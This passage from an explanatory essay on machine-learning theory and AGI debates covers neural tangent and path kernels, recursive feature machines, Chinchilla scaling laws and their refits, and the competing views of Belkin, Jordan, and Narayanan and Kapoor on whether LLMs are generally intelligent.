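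In the rent example from earlier, the kernel never changes if the model has no hidden layers and is just rent = w₁ + w₂u, where u is the floor area in hundreds of square metres. The model's gradient is (1, u), so K(u, u′) = 1 + uu′. If both weights start at zero, training on the flats of 40, 60 and 100 square metres gives those flats αs of about −1,886, −421 and 2,507. The similarities of a 300-square-metre flat to the three are 2.2, 2.8 and 4, and the weighted sum is €4,700, which is the right rent, whereas the Gaussian kernel gave €1,200.

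Both models are kernel machines, but only one relies on near neighbours. The linear model does well here because rents in the example happen to follow a straight line, which suits its kernel. We therefore can't predict much about how a kernel machine will handle unfamiliar inputs without knowing its kernel.

### Domingos's theorem

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made a much broader claim. His result needs no infinite width and applies to any architecture. He follows the weights along the whole path they take during training and adds up the tangent kernel at every point of it, which gives what he calls the path kernel. In the limit of very small steps, the trained model is

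f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where K is now the path kernel, b is the output of the untrained model, and aᵢ measures how strongly example i was still pushing on the output during training, on average.

Domingos concluded from this that the weights of a deep network are a superposition of its training examples, and he described kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data". He also doubted that deep learning discovers new representations, because on his account it uses features fixed in advance, the gradients of a predefined function. If he is right, deep networks lack the main advantage that Bengio and LeCun claimed for them.

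In Domingos's formula, the weights aᵢ and the constant b depend on the new input x, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine, such as an SVM, they are the same for every input. Domingos mentions this difference in a remark after the proof. It is important because if the weights could vary freely with x, the formula could represent any function, since one could set a₁ to whatever value gives the desired answer and the other weights to zero. Domingos's weights can't vary freely because they come from the training errors, but Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, still found their dependence on x hard to interpret.

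They prefer to stop one step earlier in the proof. They point out that the mathematics shows the network's *rate of change* is exactly a kernel machine at each moment. The trained network is then the starting network plus a long series of kernel machines, each with its own kernel.

In this form the weights no longer depend on x, but the similarity measure is not fixed. Training the same network on the same pictures with different labels would produce a different kernel.

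A network's output is a weighted sum of the activity of the units in the layer just below it, so the gradient of the output for each of these last-layer weights is the activity of one unit. Part of the tangent kernel therefore compares two inputs by the features that the network computes for them. When training alters those features, it also alters which inputs count as similar. Domingos is right that the designer fixes the form of the function in advance, but the gradients also depend on the weights, which training sets. His theorem seems to me to describe feature learning in the language of kernels, and I don't see it as a reason to doubt that feature learning happens.

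Some critics might object that real training takes steps of finite size, so the theorem is only approximate. Two later papers weaken this objection. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact kernel formula for classifiers of finite size trained with finite steps, and *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) notes that the original theorem also covers step sizes that vary during training. Domingos left open whether the theorem extends to all the variants of gradient descent that developers use.

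He also offered the theorem as an explanation of why networks can fail badly on inputs far from their training examples, as kernel estimators tend to do when inputs have many dimensions. This explanation works only if the learned kernel treats just nearby inputs as similar. But the same paper points out that the path kernel can also treat distant inputs as similar, such as the peaks of a sine wave.

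Courtois and colleagues tested how well networks generalize beyond their training examples. On simple problems, the networks found the right function, and the tangent kernel helped to explain their predictions. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on shapes too different from those in training. This is evidence of a limit in the networks tested. But the theorem applies equally to the successes and the failures, so it can't explain the difference between them.

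### What a fixed kernel misses

Arora and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses if its kernel stays fixed. They found a way to calculate the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly. They then compared it with finite networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Some of the designs used global average pooling, which averages each detector's response over the whole picture. The table gives the percentage of test images each model classified correctly.

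| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The best kernel was 77.43% accurate, against 82.92% for the finite network of the same design. Kernels were more accurate than networks at the shallowest depths, though the three-layer network without pooling did not fit its training data completely. Without pooling, the networks' accuracy rose by almost 16 points between 3 and 21 layers, while the kernels' accuracy did not improve.

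A gap of five or six points is smaller than the NORB results would suggest. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the networks' advantage on NORB came from their convolutional design, which can also be built into a kernel. Pooling alone added about 10 points to the better kernels. To make the comparison fair, the researchers left out several standard training aids, such as batch normalisation and extra distorted images, so networks could do better than these results.

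Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach used the term lazy training for training in which the weights stay so close to their starting values that the linearised network approximates the full network well. According to Arora and colleagues, they argued that this case may be too simple to explain the success of deep learning. Unlike in feature learning, the features in lazy training stay fixed. They are the gradients at the starting weights, and the data determine only how to combine them. The CIFAR-10 gap fits the idea that feature learning matters, but finite networks also differ from infinite ones in other ways, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of feature learning.

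Parity gives a cleaner argument. The full parity problem from the 2007 chapter is a slightly unfair test of kernels, because someone who knew the task could choose a kernel that solves it from a single example. Suppose instead that the answer depends on whether three particular bits of a 32-bit string contain an odd number of 1s, and the learner doesn't know which three. There are 4,960 possible triples, and each defines a different function. If the answers are coded as +1 and −1, these functions are uncorrelated with each other over random strings.

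With n examples, a fixed kernel can produce only weighted sums of n functions, K(x, x₁) to K(x, xₙ), plus a constant. Each of the 4,960 possible triples defines a function uncorrelated with the others, and a much smaller number of kernel functions can't match them all. Averaged over the triples, even the best weights explain at most n/4,960 of the variation in the answers, which is 10% for 496 examples. This limit applies to every kernel chosen without knowing the triple, including the kernel of an infinitely wide network. A learner that could check each triple against the data would need only about 20 random examples, because a wrong triple has about one chance in a million of matching them all.

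A network could exploit this by putting more weight on the three relevant bits in its first layer. The argument doesn't establish how quickly ordinary training would find them. But according to *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025), theorists have proved that kernel methods can need more examples than networks that learn features.

### Kernels that learn features

If fixed features are the problem, another solution is a kernel method that learns its features. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan and Beaglehole, 2022) introduced such a method, called recursive feature machines. *Science* published the work in 2024, with Parthe Pandit and Mikhail Belkin as additional authors.

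A recursive feature machine starts by fitting an ordinary kernel method. It then measures how the prediction changes with each part of the input, which requires the gradient with respect to the input x and not, as before, the weights. Averaging over the training examples gives a table of numbers called the average gradient outer product:

AGOP = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The machine uses a power of this table as a matrix W that stretches some directions of the input and shrinks others. It then fits the kernel method again with the similarity K(Wx, Wx′) and repeats the procedure several times.

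Suppose the inputs are a flat's size and its door number. The first fit's prediction might change by €15 for each square metre and by about €1 for each step in the door number, up for some flats and down for others. The diagonal entries of the AGOP are then about 225 and 1, and the off-diagonal entries are close to zero because the increases and decreases roughly cancel out. W, the square root of the AGOP, multiplies sizes by 15 and leaves door numbers unchanged, so a difference in size now counts 15 times as much as an equal difference in door number. The next fit can therefore depend mostly on size.

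Radhakrishnan and Beaglehole reported state-of-the-art results on tabular data (data in rows and columns). They also proposed that fully connected networks learn features by the same mechanism. That proposal is still open to dispute, and *The Features at Convergence Theorem* gives another account of the features networks learn.

Theorists have made the most progress on linear versions of recursive feature machines. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, found that a linear version beat deep linear networks at filling in the missing entries of a table with a simple underlying structure. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, proved that the features learned from n noisy examples stay close, at every round, to those learned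 from unlimited data. The error shrinks like √(d/n), where d is the dimension of the problem, so quadrupling the number of examples halves the error.

These results weaken the case for treating kernels and networks as rivals. Bengio and LeCun objected to similarity measures fixed in advance, and kernel methods don't have to use one. But W only stretches and combines the original inputs. Learning W can make the method ignore an irrelevant input, such as a door number, but can't make it recognize a letter wherever it appears unless the kernel already allows for that. Good results on tabular data are therefore little evidence that such a method could do the work of an LLM.

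### Belkin's two claims

The case of Belkin, a machine-learning theorist at the University of California San Diego, is a useful test of whether this mathematics commits anyone to a view about AGI. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) started from the puzzle that deep networks often fit their training data perfectly, errors included, and still do well on new data. Classical theory gave little reason to expect this.

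The researchers found the same thing in kernel machines on six real datasets and two artificial ones, even after deliberately corrupting many of the labels. They also proved that most of the error bounds that had attracted theorists to kernel methods become useless in this situation as the dataset grows. Since a kernel machine amounts to a two-layer network with a fixed first layer, they argued that nobody was likely to understand deep networks before understanding this simpler case. Their argument is about what to study first and doesn't imply any limit on what deep networks can do.

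Eight years later, Belkin and three colleagues wrote the essay on AGI that Daily Nous summarised, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). In this invited comment for *Nature*, they answered yes. According to Johnson's account for the university, they argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design or superhuman ability, since individual people would fail most of those tests.

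They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text alone. In one study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next tier is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They think current LLMs meet the lower two tiers.

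Chen and colleagues also reply to the complaint that LLMs need far more data than children. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. This is true of chess, but their argument assumes that intelligence is the skill someone ends up with, while Chollet defines it as the efficiency of acquiring new skills. They answer the objection that LLMs do not set their own goals by saying that an oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent.

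Several critics replied that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence, or at least not enough. Vannacci argued in *AI and the human mind* (*Nature*, 2026) that people and LLMs are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully knows how human minds produce their behaviour, but engineers built LLMs and know the principle they work on, the statistical optimisation of word prediction. He thinks this principle already explains what the models do without appealing to intelligence, and that establishing AGI would require finding behaviour the known mechanism could not fully explain.

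This sets a test that no machine could pass, because some physical or computational mechanism accounts for everything a machine does. A complete account of a chess program's code is compatible with the claim that it plays chess well, and the same seems true here. It also matters how much "the known mechanism" explains. Domingos's formula connects every output to the training examples far more precisely than the phrase "word prediction" does, but one still can't use it to predict whether a model will solve a new problem without working out what the model has learned. Leon Bergen, one of Belkin's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

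The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the point in the discussion at Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table could give all the right answers in a typed conversation, and nobody would call it intelligent. He argued that inferring intelligence from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation, and should take account of everything known about how the behaviour was produced. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* objects that the essay assumes functionalism, the view that a system is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were.

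Maudlin is right that mechanism is relevant evidence, and his example refutes a purely behavioural definition. But we learn less from it about LLMs, because the useful thing to know about a mechanism is how it handles new cases. Even the three-flat kernel machine could price a flat it had never seen, which a look-up table cannot do.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, give an example of how to find out. When people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources, their verdicts often matched, but the models gave confident ratings where people withheld judgment because the evidence was thin. This supports the paper's claim that similar outputs can come from different processes, but it is also a difference in behaviour, which the researchers found by testing more than the final verdict. The paper's broader label for LLMs, "statistical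 approximation", doesn't identify any such difference, because it applies to good and bad approximations alike.

Belkin's two claims are consistent, because the earlier one concerns how to explain deep networks and the later one what LLMs can do. A mathematical description can settle what a method can do if it rules something out. The count of triples does this for kernels fixed in advance, however they are fitted. Domingos's theorem rules out very little, because it covers every model that gradient descent can train, and would cover brains too if they learn that way. To prove mathematically that LLMs have a ceiling, a critic would need a limit that still holds when training can change the features, and the kernel theorems don't supply one. They don't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion either, which has to rest on how the models perform.

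## Why do some researchers regard machine learning as statistics and engineering?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl says that deep learning is only curve fitting because he thinks it lacks a particular ability. Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley and at Inria in Paris, objects instead to measuring machine learning against human minds. He thinks machine learning should grow into a new branch of engineering, and that the comparison distracts people from building it well.

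### Why researchers avoided the name AI

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards it in two months. They were far too optimistic, and so were many of their successors. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen well short of its promises, and most British universities lost their funding for AI research.

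A panel of AAAI (2025), the main scientific society for AI, recalled that over-promising had led to several "winters" and that other computer scientists often viewed the field with scepticism. Because of this history, the panel said, even many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" before deep learning took off, and stressed that their work was rigorous statistics. They also learned to leave speculation about the future to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom.

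Researchers who asked for money to build an intelligent machine invited comparison with Dartmouth, so it made sense to be cautious and promise something a funder could check, such as a lower error rate on handwritten digits. But the statistical label was also accurate, especially for kernel methods. Bengio and LeCun went against the custom of their field when they put the words "towards AI" in the title of their 2007 chapter.

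The name AI now attracts money, and many researchers have gone back to using it, but Jordan has not. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), he trained as a statistician and cognitive scientist and has never thought of himself as an AI researcher. He has no obvious professional reason to avoid the name today, so he presumably does it out of conviction. It would therefore be unfair to treat the tool view as a leftover from the years when the name was embarrassing.

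### Jordan's case for a new kind of engineering

Jordan (2018) began *Artificial Intelligence* with an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist noticed white spots around the heart of the fetus and said that they raised the risk of Down syndrome to one in 20. Amniocentesis could show whether the fetus had the condition, but it had about a one in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan traced the one in 20 figure to a British study done about ten years earlier with a lower-resolution machine than the hospital's. He concluded that the newer machine was probably picking up white spots that were just noise.

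In the study, the link between white spots and Down syndrome was real. The mistake was applying it to pictures from a different source, and other hospitals with new machines could be making the same mistake every day. Jordan wanted engineers to design medical systems that keep track of where data came from and whether they still apply. The story could also be read as a case for general intelligence, because a person who had it caught the error by asking a good question. But a health service can't count on having a statistician in every examination room.

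Jordan used "human-imitative AI" for the old aim of building a machine that thinks like a person. He was more interested in "societal-scale, inference-and-decision-making systems that involve machines, humans and the environment", as quoted in Equitable Growth's *We call them “AI”, but that confuses and distracts us*. Hospitals, transport networks and online markets all need such systems. He thought the idea of a rival intelligence in silicon entertained and frightened people, and distracted them from work on these systems.

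Digital Scholarship reproduces the passage in which Jordan asked whether human-imitative AI might still be the best way to build the systems he cared about. He answered first that success in imitating people had been limited and that the field was very far from its aspirations. He also argued that such success would not be sufficient, because even if a car drove as well as a person, someone would still have to design the traffic system, which might look more like air traffic control than like a road full of good drivers. Nor would it be necessary, because other kinds of engineering had managed without imitating people. Civil engineers, for example, did not start by trying to build an artificial bricklayer.

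The first answer is much less convincing now, given what LLMs can do. The second doesn't depend on it. The bricklayer example does show that engineers can make progress without imitating a worker, but the first civil engineers didn't have the option of using an artificial bricklayer. If they had, they might well have used one to build bridges sooner.

Some people who did call themselves AI researchers also supported Jordan's call for an engineering discipline. Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"*, agreed that many people had failed to separate foundational understanding from engineering, and that systems "should be built to work as claimed". She also thought that many had lost sight of how rich human intelligence is, which is a reason to study it more carefully rather than drop the subject.

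Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, extended the argument from engineering to economics. He objected that developers take a single human's cognition as their baseline, although much of human intelligence comes from society and culture, and that they treat the social effects of their technology as an afterthought. He would bring economics into the design of the system, because the people in it have their own interests and will supply data only if they benefit. In his view, more data and computing power, which the sufficiency view recommends, would not be enough on their own, and neither would the better cognitive or symbolic representations that many supporters of the component view want to add.

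A made-up drug trial illustrates why those interests matter. Suppose a regulator approves every drug that passes a trial, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A trial costs €20 million and approval is worth €1 billion. The expected profit on a useless drug is then

0.05 × €1,000 million − €20 million = €30 million

so companies have a reason to submit useless drugs, and the more of them they submit, the more the regulator will approve. The regulator can stop this by getting the chance of a lucky pass below 2%, or by making the trial more expensive. But it can't work out either number from the medical data alone. It also has to know what companies stand to gain.

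Jordan seems clearly right that a very good predictor can still be part of a badly designed system. None of this rules out a generally intelligent machine.

### Why a capable model may change little at first

Jordan's argument is mostly about what researchers should build, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus on what happens after someone builds it. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think the usual idea of "superintelligence" is incoherent.

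These researchers distinguish between methods, applications and adoption. A new method, such as the LLM, expands what computers can do. An application is a product that uses the method for some purpose, and adoption happens when people decide to use the product. Adoption then spreads through the economy, often only after firms, laws and habits have changed. Progress at one stage can be quick while the next stage is slow.

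A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, stalled between the first two stages. The health-software company Epic developed the tool, which seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in the tests the model could use information that wouldn't be available when a hospital needed the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

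These researchers argue that the outside world limits how fast developers can learn from mistakes. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, became better than any human in a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let developers collect better data, but this took more than 20 years because a car can't crash a million times to learn what to avoid. Many organisations also never write down much of what their employees know, so a model can't learn it by reading.

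They cite an August 2024 survey on adoption, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it only occasionally, so its use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Their main historical example is electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station. Factories benefited little until their owners rearranged them around production lines and retrained the workers.

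The sepsis case and the cars are good evidence that a capable method can take a long time to become a reliable product. The electricity comparison is weaker, because few technologies have been that important and AI might not resemble them. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes this objection and calls it a non sequitur to conclude from "impacts arrive gradually" that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The effects could be gradual at first and then sudden. Ezra Klein described a more modest version of the claim when he introduced Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), saying that past revolutions are similar enough to provide a road map. This version is easier to defend, but even if it is right, the timing could still be very uncertain.

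### What Narayanan changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, said that their framework would still apply if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the obstacles are outside the systems. They also told readers not to adopt their view just because GPT-5 was disappointing. They expected AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities kept advancing quickly, so one model's success or failure should make little difference to their argument.

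Narayanan (2026) was a bit more cautious in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers. He called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could cause one. But he thought no lab achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. New medicines, for instance, would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

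He also said that AGI is already here in one sense. He argued that existing models are good enough to transform the economy once people have spent a couple of decades making them reliable, connecting them to other systems and changing the rules. He distinguished this sense from humanlike AI, AI that can improve itself and superintelligence, and said that none of the four implies any of the others. He was much more sceptical about humanlike AI, mainly because he thought LLMs were nowhere near as creative as the most creative people. He described his explanations for this gap as hypotheses.

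Narayanan's example from software shows that slow diffusion depends partly on what AI can do. He estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest involves deciding what to build, and then testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If AI reduced coding time to zero and the rest took as long as before, a project would take two thirds of the time, so engineers would be at most 1.5 times as productive. But a system that could also decide what to build and test the result would remove much of this limit, although a firm might still want a person to be accountable.

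Some readers think the argument doesn't justify the word "normal." In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk said that something on the scale of electricity still seems pretty abnormal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* goes further, objecting that Narayanan himself foresees AI systems that chief executives could trust with most big decisions, which would seem to require a person's general abilities. This criticism of the name is fair, but it weakens the framework less, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more capable and think people should decide how much control to give it.

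### The wrong goal, or an unreachable one?

General intelligence could be the wrong goal even if somebody reaches it. If a lab built a machine with a perfect score on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, the drug regulator would still have to deal with companies that profit from useless drugs, and hospitals would still need to know where their data came from. LeCun takes roughly the opposite position. He wants machines with human-level intelligence, though he rejects the term AGI, and he doubts that LLMs will get there.

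Supporters of the tool view sometimes make the second claim too. In 2021 The Institute quoted Jordan as saying that "for the foreseeable future" computers would not match people's ability to reason abstractly about real-world situations. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments can refute these predictions without refuting claims about incentives or the speed of adoption. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it holds up, is evidence against a low estimate of machines' abstract reasoning, but it is weaker evidence against Jordan's prediction, which was about reasoning in real-world situations.

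In practice the two claims are harder to separate, because the best use of researchers' time depends on what they can achieve. Jordan would have a strong case for working on hospitals and markets first if general intelligence were a century away, but if it were five years away, a researcher could reasonably reply that the machine will help design them, or that preparing for it is more urgent. Jordan's first answer in 2018, that the goal was still very distant, relied on this connection.

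### One model for many tasks

One LLM can now translate a letter, write a program and summarise a contract, tasks that once required separate systems. This is the most obvious objection to the tool view, because it seems to refute the idea that machine learning can only provide a separate tool for each task.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the fact and place it on what they call a ladder of generality. Each step up the ladder reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do something new. Programmable computers did this, then machine learning, and then LLMs, which often need only an instruction. On this account, even a very general system can be a tool. That is true, but it makes the label less informative. If a machine could do everything a person can, calling it a tool would describe who controls it but no longer indicate what it can do.

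Their better answer is that a general method isn't automatically a finished product. The recommendation systems of social networks use increasingly general models, yet still need around a million lines of other code. This example may not last, since LLMs are now good at writing code. Unreliability is a more persistent problem. A model that scores 70% might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, so a firm can safely use it for those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so the firm has to check everything. According to Narayanan, none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes these cases. His team found that accuracy rose dramatically over about two years of models, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concluded that, for now, an AI agent can have any two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work in high-stakes settings,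 or run without human supervision.

Jordan gave another answer in Thriving on Overload's *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025). He said that an LLM learned from text by billions of people, so anyone who uses one is interacting with "a collective, not a singular intelligence". This is a good reason to ask whether those people should share in the profits, but it does little to show that the model isn't intelligent, because by Jordan's own account people also owe much of their intelligence to others. A doctor who learned medicine from books and colleagues can still treat a patient whom those writers and colleagues never met.

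## Why might larger networks trained on more data reach general intelligence?

Supporters of the sufficiency view agree with Jordan that an LLM learns from billions of people, and think this is exactly why it could become generally intelligent. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. A network's prediction error falls predictably as developers enlarge the network and its training data.
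2. To predict varied data well, a network has to model whatever produced the data.
3. The abilities it gains in this way transfer between tasks.
4. Further training on tasks with checkable answers extends these abilities to reasoning and action.

Some researchers conclude that current methods will reach general intelligence if developers scale them up far enough. This conclusion also depends on the often unstated assumption that developers won't run out of data or money first.

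### The bitter lesson

Much of the confidence in scale comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), argued that general methods that use more computation have ended up the most effective by a large margin. He thought researchers usually treat the available computation as fixed, so they try to improve a program by building in what they know about a subject such as chess or speech. This often helps for a while, but computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it soon overtakes the hand-built one. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

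Sutton also advised researchers to stop building simple ideas about space or objects into their systems, because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He wanted them to build in only the methods that can discover this complexity.

AlexNet's win at ImageNet fits Sutton's account, but its convolutional design included built-in knowledge, so such knowledge can sometimes help. Generality is also not enough, since kernel methods are general but had trouble with large datasets. Sutton's examples support betting on methods that keep improving with more computation, but they don't establish that text prediction will keep improving all the way to general intelligence. Sutton himself has since criticised LLMs.

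### How error falls with scale

An LLM reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token of coming next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one in ten. Developers first train the model to lower its average loss on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law to the results:

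L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because people could continue most sentences in several ways. The second term is the penalty for having a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

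L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

and for ten times as many of both,

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs 100 times as much computation. The avoidable part of its loss is about half as large, 0.12 instead of 0.25. Perplexity, which is e^L, falls from 6.9 to 6.1, so the larger model's uncertainty about the next token is roughly that of a choice among 6.1 equally likely tokens instead of 6.9.

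In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure by Hoffmann's team and found that the team's published constants fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding one of the constants, β, from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit even worse.

| Constants | Floor (E) | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times both |
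|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

With the original constants, the larger model's loss is slightly below the new estimate of the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. The new estimate has a standard error of 0.03, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but the discrepancy means that researchers can't tell from these experiments how close a model is to perfect prediction.

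An earlier scaling law had already misled developers. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that developers with ten times the computation should make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla, with the 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of the example above. Chinchilla used as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but it did better on nearly every test. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traced the disagreement to three technical details, including how Kaplan's team had counted the computation in the last layer.

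Predictions far beyond the data are much less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the law to four published sets of experiments in the usual way, then looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well. They compared the resulting predictions far beyond the largest training run. The highest and lowest estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this difference was due to poor fitting, which better software can fix. But on an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75, because the curve is so flat that even a slight change in predicted loss greatly changes the estimate of computation.

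*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap between the small models and the large one grew. The premise that error falls with scale is well supported, but a forecast of the computation needed to reach a loss far below those already measured could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), noted that scaling laws have been regular so far but that influential forecasting models lack independent validation.

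### Which abilities a given loss brings

The formula predicts loss, but nobody could have used it to calculate how much better Chinchilla would be than Gopher at particular subjects. It gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only about 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's. Yet on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, although Gopher did better in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Professional forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, which Chinchilla beat more than a year early.

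Once a model has been trained, its loss does indicate something about its abilities. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) examined models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and found that perplexity, which is calculated from loss, strongly predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks, whatever the model's size. This is good evidence that loss measures something more general than skill at one task. But the study covered only one family of models and abilities that researchers already knew how to test.

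The newest evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It reports the log-perplexity (the same quantity as loss) of OpenAI's pretrained models on a held-out part of the company's own code, figures that AI companies usually keep secret. The log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. These numbers aren't comparable with Hoffmann's, because code is easier to predict than ordinary text and the models divide it into different tokens.

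Pachocki thinks loss is the best available measure of general intelligence. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at scores of around 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. The sufficiency view requires the missing abilities to appear, and his forecast doesn't show that they will.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The models improved enormously in that time, so most of the progress must have come from something other than pretraining. Perplexity then fell steeply in 2026. Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematical results arrived with the lower score, but asks how much the lower score caused them and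 how much everything was just improving at once. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because the set of held-out code is small.

### From prediction to understanding

In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known argument that learning to predict text can make a model intelligent. He used the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the murderer. To predict the next word, a reader must have followed the plot, the clues and the characters' motives. Sutskever concluded that predicting text well means understanding the reality that led people to write it. Agüera y Arcas makes a version of the same argument when he says that next-word prediction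 requires knowledge of the world.

Another version of the argument uses compression. A good predictor can store text in fewer bits because it can give short codes to the tokens it expects. In a file of ten million correct sums, giving common digits shorter codes would save some space, but a program that can add needs to store only the questions. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team that built GPT-4.5 thinks of pretraining as compression and holds that a model that predicts new data well has discovered some of the structure behind it.

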